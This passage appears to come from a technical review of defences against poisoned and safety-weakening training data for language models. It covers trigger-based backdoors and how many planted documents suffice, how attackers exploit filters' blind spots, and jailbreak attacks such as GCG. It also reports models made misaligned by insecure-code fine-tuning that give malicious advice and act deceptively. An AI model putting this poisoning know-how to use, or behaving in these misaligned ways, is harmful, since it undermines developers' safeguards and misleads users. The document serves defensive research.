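*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend with model size. Its poison had no trigger and made models favour one named entity over another. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also reports that sensitivity to poison changes with model size and during training. So 250 isn't a universal number, but a defender should still count planted documents rather than be reassured that they make up a small percentage of the data.

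### Tracing a bad output back to the data

Once a backdoor has fired, training-data attribution can serve as forensics.

1. Save the bad output and the prompt that produced it.
2. Score every training example by its estimated influence on that output, and rank them.
3. Read the top of the list and look for something the examples share.
4. Remove them, along with any other examples that share the same feature.
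5. Retrain the model and check whether the behaviour has gone.

The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. If a person can spot the trigger after reading ten planted examples, an ordinary text search will find most of the others. Removing only some of the planted examples may also be enough, since 100 documents were too few to create a backdoor in the pretraining experiments above.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the ranking step. It comes from the Singapore team that concluded in 2024 that influence functions mostly fail on large language models. The team poisoned 5% of 5,000 ordinary instructions by adding a short trigger to the prompt and changing the sentiment of the answer. After fine-tuning on this data, three models with seven or eight billion weights responded to the trigger over 99% of the time. In a separate test, the team mixed 250 harmful examples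 with 4,750 clean ones. The table gives the share of the 250 top-ranked examples that were planted, as a range over the three models. A random ranking would score 5% in both tests.

| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoor examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 10–23% | 4–6% |
| TracIn | 13–21% | 5–7% |
| LESS (a refined gradient similarity) | 24–29% | 5–8% |
| Representation gradient tracing | 97–99% | 99.7–99.9% |

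The gradient methods barely did better than chance at finding the backdoor examples. Removing the 250 examples ranked highest by the best of these methods would have deleted about 19 of the 250 planted ones.

Representation gradient tracing, the team's own method, ignores the weights and works with hidden states, the activations at each token. For every example it takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which summarises what the model has read. It then takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the answer, which gives the direction in which that state would have to change to make the answer more likely. Joining the two lists gives a signature h, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two signatures:

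$$I(z,q) = \cos\big(h(z),\,h(q)\big), \qquad h = \big[\,H_{\text{last}},\ \nabla_{H}L_{\text{first}}\,\big]$$

The method uses the layer where hidden states differ most from those of the previous layer, or the last layer if no single layer stands out.

### Why look-alike examples defeat gradient scores

A poisoned example in this test is almost entirely an ordinary example. Its gradient is mostly about the subject, the wording and the format of the answer, with a small part due to the trigger. Write the gradient of a planted example i as sᵢ + t, where t is the part due to the trigger, and the gradient of the triggered query as s_q + t. If t is at right angles to the ordinary parts, gradient similarity gives

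$$(s_q + t)\cdot(s_i + t) = s_q\cdot s_i + \lVert t\rVert^2$$

for a planted example and just s_q·s_j for a clean example j. The ordinary term varies a great deal from one example to the next, depending on whether the example happens to resemble the query. Suppose that these scores follow a bell curve and that the trigger adds a tenth of a standard deviation. The top 250 of the 5,000 examples would then be about 6% planted, much like the real results. To reach 98%, the trigger would have to add about five standard deviations.

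Answer length also adds noise. Li and colleagues found that short answers have larger gradients, which inflates their scores in methods that use a plain dot product. Confident answers get scores that are too low, because of the vanishing gradients that Yu and colleagues identified.

Redundancy makes the task harder still, even for an accurate method. When 250 examples teach the same backdoor, removing any one of them has almost no effect because the other 249 remain, so a small error in estimating that effect can scramble the ranking. The comparison left out EK-FAC and MAGIC, two of the most accurate attribution methods, and it would be useful to know whether they do better on planted data.

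A third test supports the resemblance explanation. Li and colleagues planted 100 examples in a set of 1,000 to teach the models that the chemical symbol for silver is Na. Few of the clean examples had anything to do with silver, so the planted ones stood out. On average, 76 to 98% of the ten examples the influence function ranked highest were planted.

Representation gradient tracing may have achieved its near-perfect scores by detecting resemblance rather than cause, as in the team's 2024 tests. Every triggered prompt contained the same token, and every planted answer had the same change of tone. Finding resemblance may be good enough for forensics, but an attacker can also plant documents that describe the unwanted behaviour in ordinary prose and don't resemble the triggered output. Hu and colleagues found that these survived post-training better than demonstrations did. In Yu and colleagues'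 experiments, where models learned facts from documents, methods that compare representations did badly.

### Screening a training set without a known trigger

A developer who has seen no bad output has no query to trace, so the filter has to recognise planted examples from the examples alone. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, do this by measuring how widely each example's gradient is spread. They calculate the gradient for the network's output layer, which is a large matrix, and find its 16 largest singular values. These give the strength of the matrix along its main directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares p₁ to p₁₆, and the score is their normalised entropy:

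$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j\log p_j$$

The score is near 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all are equally strong. Planted examples score high, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the model has to learn the ordinary task and the link between trigger and response from them at the same time. The filter plots the scores, looks for a dip between a low group and a high group, and removes everything above the dip. If there is no clear dip, it uses a fixed cutoff of 0.7.

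In tests on Llama 2 with 10% of the data poisoned, the filter caught every planted example in all 16 combinations of four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger. The attacks then failed completely. On three datasets, at least 94% of the flagged examples were planted, but on the fourth, WebQA, only 54 to 58% were. When the data contained no poison, the filter removed 10.6% of WebQA but less than 1% of each of the other datasets.

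All the attacks added the same phrase with a malicious link to the end of the answer, so a search for repeated phrases might have caught them too. A version designed to evade the filter included more of the legitimate answer but kept the link, and the filter still caught it. The results don't show whether the filter would catch a backdoor whose answers look normal.

Zhao and colleagues compared it with two filters that cluster examples and treat one cluster as suspicious. GraCeFul, which clusters gradients, flagged almost no clean examples in the poisoned datasets, but it missed about a tenth of the planted ones in WebQA. When WebQA contained no planted examples, GraCeFul still flagged nearly half of it. CUBE, which clusters hidden states, caught at least 98% of planted examples, though on most datasets well over half of what it flagged was clean. The fourth defence, ONION, deletes words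 that make a text less predictable to a language model. With ONION, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time in 11 of the 16 tests, and the model answered far fewer ordinary questions correctly. A perplexity filter like this could catch documents full of gibberish, but it would find little to detect in a planted document written in fluent prose.

### Why most alarms are false

These tests used far more poison than a real attack might. Suppose 250 documents in a million are planted, and a filter catches 99% of planted documents while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. It flags about 248 planted documents and 9,998 clean ones, so only 2.4% of the flagged documents are planted, and someone checking them by hand would read about 41 for each planted one. For half of the flagged documents to be planted, the filter could wrongly flag only about 1 in 4,000 clean ones.

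The share of GradSentry's alarms that would be real depends heavily on the dataset, because its false-alarm rate on clean data varies. If it caught all 250 poisoned documents, about 29% of its alarms would be real at its best false-alarm rate, 0.06%, but only about 0.2% would be real at its WebQA rate.

Still, a developer who deletes every flagged document without reading it has much less to worry about. In the example, they lose 1% of their clean data and leave two or three planted documents behind, far fewer than the 100 that failed to install even a gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter must catch nearly every planted document, because so few can be enough for an attack to succeed. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a filter can miss more than this, at least for fine-tuning. GraCeFul left between 35 and 40 planted examples in WebQA, and the attacks still failed.

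The stronger argument for near-perfect recall is that attackers adapt. If each planted document has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who wants 250 to survive needs to plant about 25,000. But if the filter misses a particular style of document, the attacker can write all 250 in that style. An average catch rate measured on known attacks gives little evidence of whether such a style exists.

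Filters that score each document separately can also miss effects that depend on the rest of the data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. No list contained a German word. In a test closer to a safety problem, adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under a particular system prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

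Their explanation is a small regression model. In the poisoned data the task and the trigger always appear together, so training can attribute the behaviour to either, and it favours the task because that takes a smaller change to the model. Clean examples of the same task rule this out and leave only the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the strength of the backdoor is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

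where q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists blaming the task and the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and q at 1, L is 0.03 for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 0.76 after adding the 100,000 clean ones. The model doesn't explain why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes works without clean data.

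A developer could take the sensible precaution of training a test model on a suspicious dataset alone, see nothing wrong, and still get a backdoor after adding that data to the main training set.

### When only the model is available

Someone who has a model but not its training data can look for the backdoor's trigger instead. To measure how well this works, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They assumed the defender can read the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests, but has no clean version of the model for comparison.

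The simplest method worked best. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, inserted each one into about 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Methods that use gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one. They instead produced jailbreaks, which are strings that break a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

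The token search was tested under favorable conditions. The trigger was always among the candidates, and Hughes and colleagues inserted each candidate at the position the attacker had used in training. Even so, searching one model took about 3.6 million prompts. Testing every ordered pair of tokens from the same pool would raise the number of candidates from 24,000 to 576 million. In some cases, the trigger ranking first also means little, because in one safety classifier 97% of random tokens flipped the answer just as the trigger did.

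To separate backdoors from jailbreaks, they used a measure related to curvature. Let B be how strongly the model's internal state signals refusal. They calculate how sensitive B is to joint changes in the weights θ and the input x, and compare that sensitivity with and without a candidate c:

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x)}, \qquad \sigma_1 = \Big\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\Big\rVert$$

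A real trigger should bypass the refusal mechanism and so lower the sensitivity. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, Hughes and colleagues had set the cutoff at 0.70 before reporting results at 0.80, so the 0.80 cutoff needs testing on new models.

Triggers based on meaning may be easier to find than their variety suggests, because a model trained to respond to one can also respond to related ones. A model that had learned to respond to phrases referring to Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time, so a defender could find the backdoor without guessing the exact words. A company running the model can also check inputs as they arrive. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) does this by looking for a word that dominates both the model's attention and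 its gradients.

### Records of where data came from, and what each defence costs

Provenance records track the source of each document and how the developer used it, so using them doesn't require recognising poison by its content. Once a developer confirms that one document was planted, they can use the records to find everything else from the same source. Hu and colleagues recommend favouring trusted sources for this reason, although an attacker can spread documents over many sites.

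Records of training data help only if they are accurate, and an insider could secretly train on different data. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check for this. After each training step, an auditor repeats the update for the last layer or layers, using the batch of data the trainer declared, and compares the resulting weights with the trainer's. This takes about a third as long as the training step. In tests on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, the check detected batches in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. But it proves only that the trainer used the declared data, so it doesn't detect poison that was already in that data.

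The table compares the main approaches. The attribution times are for 5,000 examples and a model with seven billion weights, and the filter times are for datasets of 3,400 to 5,000 short questions.

| Approach | What it needs | Time | Accuracy in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based attribution | Data and a bad output | 0.5–20 hours | 4–8% of the top 250 planted |
| Representation gradient tracing | Data and a bad output | 0.4 hours | Over 99% of the top 250 planted |
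| GradSentry | Data | 2–3.5 minutes | Caught 100%; 54–99.8% of alarms real |
| Clustering (GraCeFul, CUBE) | Data | 3–16 minutes | Caught 89–100%; 19–100% of alarms real |
| Perplexity filter (ONION) | Suspicious text | Not reported | Attack still succeeded 1–99% of the time |
| Repeating training steps | Declared data and checkpoints | A third of training time | Detects undeclared data only |

GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so processing a million short documents would take 6 to 14 hours on one processor. That is fast enough for fine-tuning data, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it on pretraining.

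Deep learning theory contributed little to the methods that did best. Li and colleagues got the idea of tracing hidden states from experiments on steering models, and GradSentry relies on a pattern that its inventors observed and explain but do not derive. The clearest link to theory is in ToxScreen, where Hughes and colleagues justify looking for backdoors in the curvature by citing Keenan and colleagues' detector, which uses the Bayesian influence function.

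## Finding hazardous data and harmless-looking data that weakens safety

Training data can make a model dangerous even if nobody has tampered with it. Some documents contain hazardous information, such as how to make a virus spread more easily, and a person or a classifier can recognise them by reading them. Other examples look harmless but weaken a model's safeguards. Attribution may be better than reading at finding these, because it estimates how an example changes the model, whatever the example is about.

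### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for content filtering. They wanted to keep open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, but an attacker with the weights can undo these within several hundred fine-tuning steps. O'Brien and colleagues instead used a two-stage filter to remove the hazardous biology from the pretraining data.

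1. A language model draws up a list of key terms from 24,453 biology documents. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms pass, which clears about 92% of the pretraining data.
2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the rest and removes those that score above a threshold.

Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 processors. The main pretraining data went through the keyword list alone, which removed 8.4% of documents. On the last 50 billion tokens of training, the keyword list removed 9.4% of documents and the full filter removed 5.0%.

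The models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens. When asked about hazardous biology without multiple-choice options, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this, more than ten times as much as existing post-training safeguards could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, but fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid it.

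Filtering didn't help when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, because the models used the passage. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The tests also used harmless facts in place of dangerous ones, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a model could help build a weapon.

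Keyword filtering needs no theory of learning, and it is a strong baseline for finding data on dangerous biology because that subject has a distinctive vocabulary. Data that makes a model more likely to go along with harmful requests has no distinctive vocabulary to filter for.

### Influence functions against ordinary classifiers

Toxic language is also easy for a classifier to recognise, so it can be used to compare classifiers directly with attribution. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 160 million weights on a billion tokens of web text. They used EK-FAC to find the examples that contributed most to toxic completions, removed them and retrained. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the data reduced toxicity by 33% but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

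Filtering the data with an off-the-shelf toxicity classifier worked better, lowering the same model's toxicity score by 39% without making its predictions worse. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because it also scored the results.

Coalson and colleagues found that the highest-scoring documents were often full of punctuation and common words like "the", which help a model write toxic and harmless text alike. A single score per document also hides a toxic sentence inside a long, harmless page. They therefore scored each token separately and subtracted its influence on harmless completions:

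$$S_{ij} = (\bar g_{\text{toxic}} - \bar g_{\text{harmless}})^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_{ij}$$

Here ℓᵢⱼ is the loss on token j of document i, and each ḡ is the average gradient of the loss on one type of completion. The resulting method, IF-Guide, selects about 2% of the training tokens and trains the model to make them less likely.

A model with a billion weights originally produced at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts for 59% of test prompts. Filtering with the classifier reduced this to 36%, and IF-Guide reduced it to 6.5%. IF-Guide also raised the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, from 18.7 to 22.2. Using the method during fine-tuning avoided nearly all of this increase.

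IF-Guide penalises the tokens it selects, while the classifier's filter only removes documents, so the result doesn't show that influence scores find toxic data better than a classifier does. A classifier that chose tokens for the same penalty might have worked as well.

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, compared the methods more directly. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among about 42,000 others and ranked every example by its gradient similarity to a few known unsafe examples, called queries. They first tried using the model's own unsafe answers as queries, but these were long and consisted mostly of harmless words, which obscured the signal. So they still needed a moderation classifier, which picked out fewer than 200 suspicious training examples, and human reviewers, who confirmed which of these were unsafe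 and could serve as queries.

Pan and colleagues measured detection by average precision, which is 100% if every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. On one dataset, attribution scored 52% and the best classifier 45%. On the other, attribution scored 74% and the best classifier 86%, probably because that dataset resembled the classifier's training data. When they removed each method's top 100 examples and retrained, attribution gave the safest model in all four comparisons. The margins were small, however. The test sets contained only 20 and 30 prompts, and in two of the comparisons attribution beat the best classifier by a single prompt. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods, also reports that attribution improved safety more than a classifier did in one of its settings.

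Attribution has a clearer advantage where no ready-made classifier exists. Pan and colleagues planted 150 biographies with gender-biased job labels among 10,000 ordinary ones. Gradient similarity found them with an average precision of 47 to 53%, compared with 9% for a general-purpose text-embedding model. Removing the 100 top-ranked examples nearly eliminated the bias in one model but only reduced the gap between the sexes from 0.16 to 0.14 in the other.

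### Harmless examples that weaken safeguards

Fine-tuning on harmless instructions can make a model easier to jailbreak, and a small part of the data may be responsible. In 2024 Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson selected 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers and differed from those of safe ones. After fine-tuning on these examples, the model answered over 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or maths questions.

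Training on two unrelated texts can change a model's weights in similar directions, and comparing the texts' gradients can detect this. For example, thousands of quick, direct answers to harmless questions might strengthen a general habit of answering immediately, including when the model should refuse. If those are maths questions, they contain nothing for a content filter to flag.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, turned this idea into a filter for large datasets. Most of them work at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, needs little computation because it compresses gradients heavily. It takes the two vectors that make up a layer's gradient at each token, which EK-FAC also uses, and shortens each to 32 numbers by random projection. Adding up their products over the tokens gives a 32-by-32 matrix for the layer. It then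 approximates that matrix by the product of just two vectors, u and v, and so stores 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The similarity between a training example z and an unsafe answer q is

$$s(z,q) = \sum_{\text{layers}} \big(u_z\cdot u_q\big)\big(v_z\cdot v_q\big)$$

They also calculate gradients only for the last four blocks of the network, which saves most of the backward pass.

When Reddy and colleagues simplified LoRIF, they dropped its correction for curvature because they needed only to rank examples, not to estimate each one's effect accurately. That reasoning is incomplete, because correcting with an inverse Hessian changes the ranking too. Their tests of speed and accuracy varied the projection size, model size, and number of blocks and tokens, but not the correction. It might have helped, since Sindlinger and colleagues found that gradient similarity was consistently worse than a method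 that uses curvature.

Reddy and colleagues searched Tulu 3, a popular collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples, using 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset as queries. Processing Tulu 3 with a small model of 0.6 billion weights took about an hour on eight H100s. They removed the 20% of examples most similar to the unsafe answers, called the rest SafeTulu, and fine-tuned four models on it. They then attacked each model with GCG, an automated jailbreak that adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Every filter removed 20% of the data.

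| Model | All data | Random removal | Language-model judge | He and colleagues' method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

The headline cut of up to 22% is the relative fall for Qwen, from 47.7% to 37.0%. SafeTulu also did best against an attack that leads the model towards harm over several turns of conversation, but that attack's success rate fell by only 3 to 7 percentage points. Performance on general tasks stayed about the same.

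The comparison with the language-model judge is less impressive than it looks. The judge rated each example from 0 to 5 for safety, and the filter broke ties at random. It removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of the examples in each of seven quite different parts of Tulu 3, including maths, coding and science. We would expect such similar rates if the judge had given nearly all of those examples the same harmless score, leaving the filter to pick among them at random. If so, the judge singled out only about 5% of the whole dataset, and most of the 20% removed was chosen at random.

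Results for other removal rates fit this explanation. On Llama 3.2 1B, the judge worked best when it removed 10% of the data. The attack then succeeded 35.0% of the time, compared with 33.7% for gradient filtering at the same rate. That difference is within the noise. Gradient filtering continued to improve up to 20%, so it probably found harmful examples that the judge missed. When either filter removed 40% of the data, the model was easier to attack than with no filtering.

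It isn't clear what the gradient filter detects. In one maths collection it removed examples with failed Python code 1.7 times as often as the average, and in another dataset it removed simple requests to write a function more often than other examples. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and don't claim that such examples cause the damage. The filter also removed about 40% of the examples in two datasets meant to teach safety. One removed example was a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography, so the filter may be reacting partly to an example's topic. Losing too many refusals could also explain why removing 40% of the data backfired.

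### Tracing emergent misalignment to insecure code

Narrow training data can cause surprisingly broad harm, known as emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could also make it give malicious advice and act deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients connect the code to these other behaviours. They collected harmful answers to ordinary questions from two models that had already become misaligned this way, then scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 matching secure ones by gradient similarity to those answers. The scores separated insecure from secure code with an AUC of 0.604 for the Qwen model and 0.865 for the Mistral model.

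The method worked only on models that were already misaligned. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the test on the original models, before the insecure-code training, the AUC fell to 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral, where 0.5 is chance. A developer could therefore use this signal to investigate a misaligned model, but not to screen code before training. The signal also didn't transfer reliably between models. When the misaligned Qwen model was used to score code against Mistral's harmful answers, the AUC was 0.247, so it tended to rank the secure code as more suspicious.

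In the Mistral result, the gradients of the insecure and secure examples may also differ simply because the misaligned model had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones. Comparing the code with harmless answers from the same model would help to rule this out.

### Attributing a concept instead of an answer

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that a single harmful answer is a poor query for searching training data because it contains much besides the harm. One of their models answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

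Their alternative uses a concept vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait. Researchers can find one for "evil", for example, by comparing activations when the model behaves maliciously and when it doesn't. Vectors for character traits are called persona vectors. The query becomes the strength of the trait, f_v = v·a, where a is the activation at one layer:

$$I(z,v) = -\nabla f_v(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z)$$

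This takes as much computation as an ordinary influence function, so Kowal and colleagues simplify it in steps. They first replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves gradient similarity. By the chain rule, each gradient with respect to the weights is a gradient with respect to the activation multiplied by a matrix of derivatives. Dropping those matrices as well leaves

$$I(z,v) \approx -\,v^{\top}\nabla_a \ell(z)$$

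This asks whether training on z would push the activation towards the trait. A rough way to measure the same push is to compare the activation on the training answer y with the activation on the answer y′ that the model would have given anyway:

$$v^{\top}\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

Runjin Chen and colleagues had introduced this score, called projection difference, in their 2025 work on persona vectors at Anthropic. The simplest version, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own answer and uses only v·a(x,y). Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions, 142 seconds with projection difference and 57 seconds with the vector filter, so the vector filter was about 20 times faster than influence functions.

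The derivation discards a lot, so the tests matter more. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models with seven and eight billion weights on four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed. The flaws were extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and maths mistakes. The researchers ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained, and had a language model rate the retrained model for "evil" from 0 to 100. For the seven-billion-weight model, the full concept method worked best on all four datasets. The faster versions often matched or beat ordinary influence functions when the training data resembled the harmful behaviour, as with extreme opinions, but were much less reliable when it didn't. The vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the maths mistakes that made a model more evil.

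A few examples caused most of the harm. Training only on the examples ranked most influential gave an evil score of around 10, compared with about 1 for the whole insecure-code dataset.

The ranking changed on ordinary post-training data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on real conversations with volunteers, which raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. This is encouraging for the simplest method, but part of the improvement could come from training on less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of data.

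The fast methods also need only the original model, unlike the gradient test for emergent misalignment, so a developer can run them before fine-tuning if they already know which trait to look for.

### Predicting unexpected lessons from preference data

The interpretability company Goodfire tries to avoid having to name the trait in advance. Its method is for preference data, which gives a preferred answer and a rejected one for each prompt. Training on these pairs teaches a model whatever tends to distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones, which may include things nobody intended, such as flattery or more emojis.

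Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, run the dataset through the model before training and use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into many candidate concepts. Statistical tests then show which concepts are more common in the preferred answers. The theory behind this is that the best model π\* for a reward r, if it must also stay close to the original model π₀, is

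$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where β controls how close it must stay. If the reward is a sum of separate scores for concepts such as helpfulness and flattery, training amplifies each concept according to its score. A developer can then subtract the unwanted ones, though real concepts often overlap.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that these predictions matched what models learned with an R² of 0.9. In a widely used open dataset of about 260,000 pairs, the method found examples that weakened safeguards. Many presented a harmful request as fiction, and the preferred answer complied. The method also found a cluster that taught the model to praise nonsensical questions about physics. Tests of overall flattery had missed this because average flattery hardly changed.

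Finding a problem was easier than fixing it. Goodfire restored the safeguards while keeping most of the performance gains, but it only partly removed the flattery about physics and a habit of inventing web links. In a controlled test, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the data and tried four ways to stop a model from learning them. Filtering out the tokens that expressed a trait was less reliable for broad traits than the other three methods. One of those was inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait during training, so that the model associates the trait with the instruction and doesn't show it later without one.

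### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is the hardest case for any data filter. They gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate data with no visible connection to that trait, such as lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on this data acquired the trait, but generally only if both models had started from the same base model.

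A short calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has slightly different weights θ + Δ. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student trains to match the teacher's output with a squared loss, one step changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's difference is

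$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So, to first order, training on the teacher's outputs never moves the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer, whatever the outputs are about. If the two models start from different weights, Δ is no longer small and the argument fails.

A content filter can't catch this, because a list of numbers has no suspicious content. A gradient method could in principle, since the effect is a change in the weights. But the signal is probably spread thinly across all the lists, so it would make more sense to score whole datasets than to rank individual examples. The scoring model would also need to share the student's starting weights, so SimpleLoRIF's method of using one small model to screen data for others would probably miss the effect. A vector filter would work only if reading the numbers activated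 the model's concept of owls.

Neither Reddy and colleagues nor Kowal and colleagues tested their methods on subliminal learning, and there is no well-known case of an attribution method detecting it. For now, the most practical precaution is to record which model generated each piece of training data and to avoid data from any model with suspect behaviour, particularly one that shares a base model with the model being trained.

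### What frontier companies use

O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several frontier developers had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

There is even less public information about attribution. Anthropic researchers have worked on influence functions for large models and on persona vectors, so the company may use them internally. However, no frontier developer is publicly known to have filtered a released model's training data this way. The strongest claims of practical value come from DatologyAI and Goodfire, which both have a commercial interest in tools for improving training data.

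## Scaling rules that make small experiments informative about large models

Few safety researchers can afford to train a model of frontier size, so most of their experiments use models with between a few million and several billion weights. To find out whether a result carries over to larger models, they can repeat the experiment at several sizes and look for a trend. But a poor choice of learning rate, batch size or other hyperparameters at one size can be mistaken for an effect of size. Deep learning theory has produced rules for adjusting these settings as models grow, and developers of large models already use them to save compute.

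### When bad tuning looks like an effect of size

Suppose a team has two chat models that refuse harmful requests equally well. One has a width (the number of units in each layer) of 256 and the other 4,096. The team fine-tunes both on the same harmless data with a learning rate of 0.001. Afterwards the small model answers 5% of harmful requests and the large one 20%, so the team concludes that larger models lose their safeguards more easily.

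However, the same learning rate is a much bigger step for the wider model. Because the model is 16 times as wide, each update can shift its internal signals up to 16 times as far. If the team divided the large model's learning rate by 16, it might answer only 4% of harmful requests, which would reverse the conclusion. These percentages are made up, but safety results do depend on the learning rate. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), models became more harmful as the learning rate rose above 0.00005, until the effect levelled off. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that lower learning rates did less damage to a model's safeguards. At 0.00001, attacks succeeded only 13.9% of the time, even with the riskiest of five training datasets.

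Emergent misalignment seems to depend on tuning in a similar way. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compares misalignment scores with loss on the fine-tuning data across models fine-tuned with different learning schedules. The correlation reached 0.86 on one set of questions. So if one model looks more misaligned than another, it may simply have fitted the bad data more closely.

Safety researchers rarely check for this. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), they usually run each fine-tuning experiment once, with one set of fixed settings, because of the cost, and have mostly not explored different learning rates or optimisers.

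### Why the learning rate has to shrink with width

Most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size. Every weight therefore moves by about η per step, however large or small its gradient is. A unit in a hidden layer of width n adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j x_j$$

Suppose the inputs have a size of about 1. Engineers give the weights random starting values with a size of about 1/√n. The terms then have random signs and largely cancel, so h has a size of about 1.

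The updates don't cancel in this way. The gradient for weight j is g·x_j, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. Adam keeps roughly the sign of this and discards the size, so on a single example the first step changes h by

$$\Delta h = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g\,x_j)\big)\,x_j = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_j| \approx \pm\,\eta\,n$$

Every term shifts h in the same direction. With η at 0.001, one step shifts h by about 0.26 at a width of 256 and by about 4.1, four times the size of the signal, at a width of 4,096. To keep the shift the same at every width, η has to be proportional to 1/n. If the narrower model keeps 0.001, the wider one needs 0.0000625.

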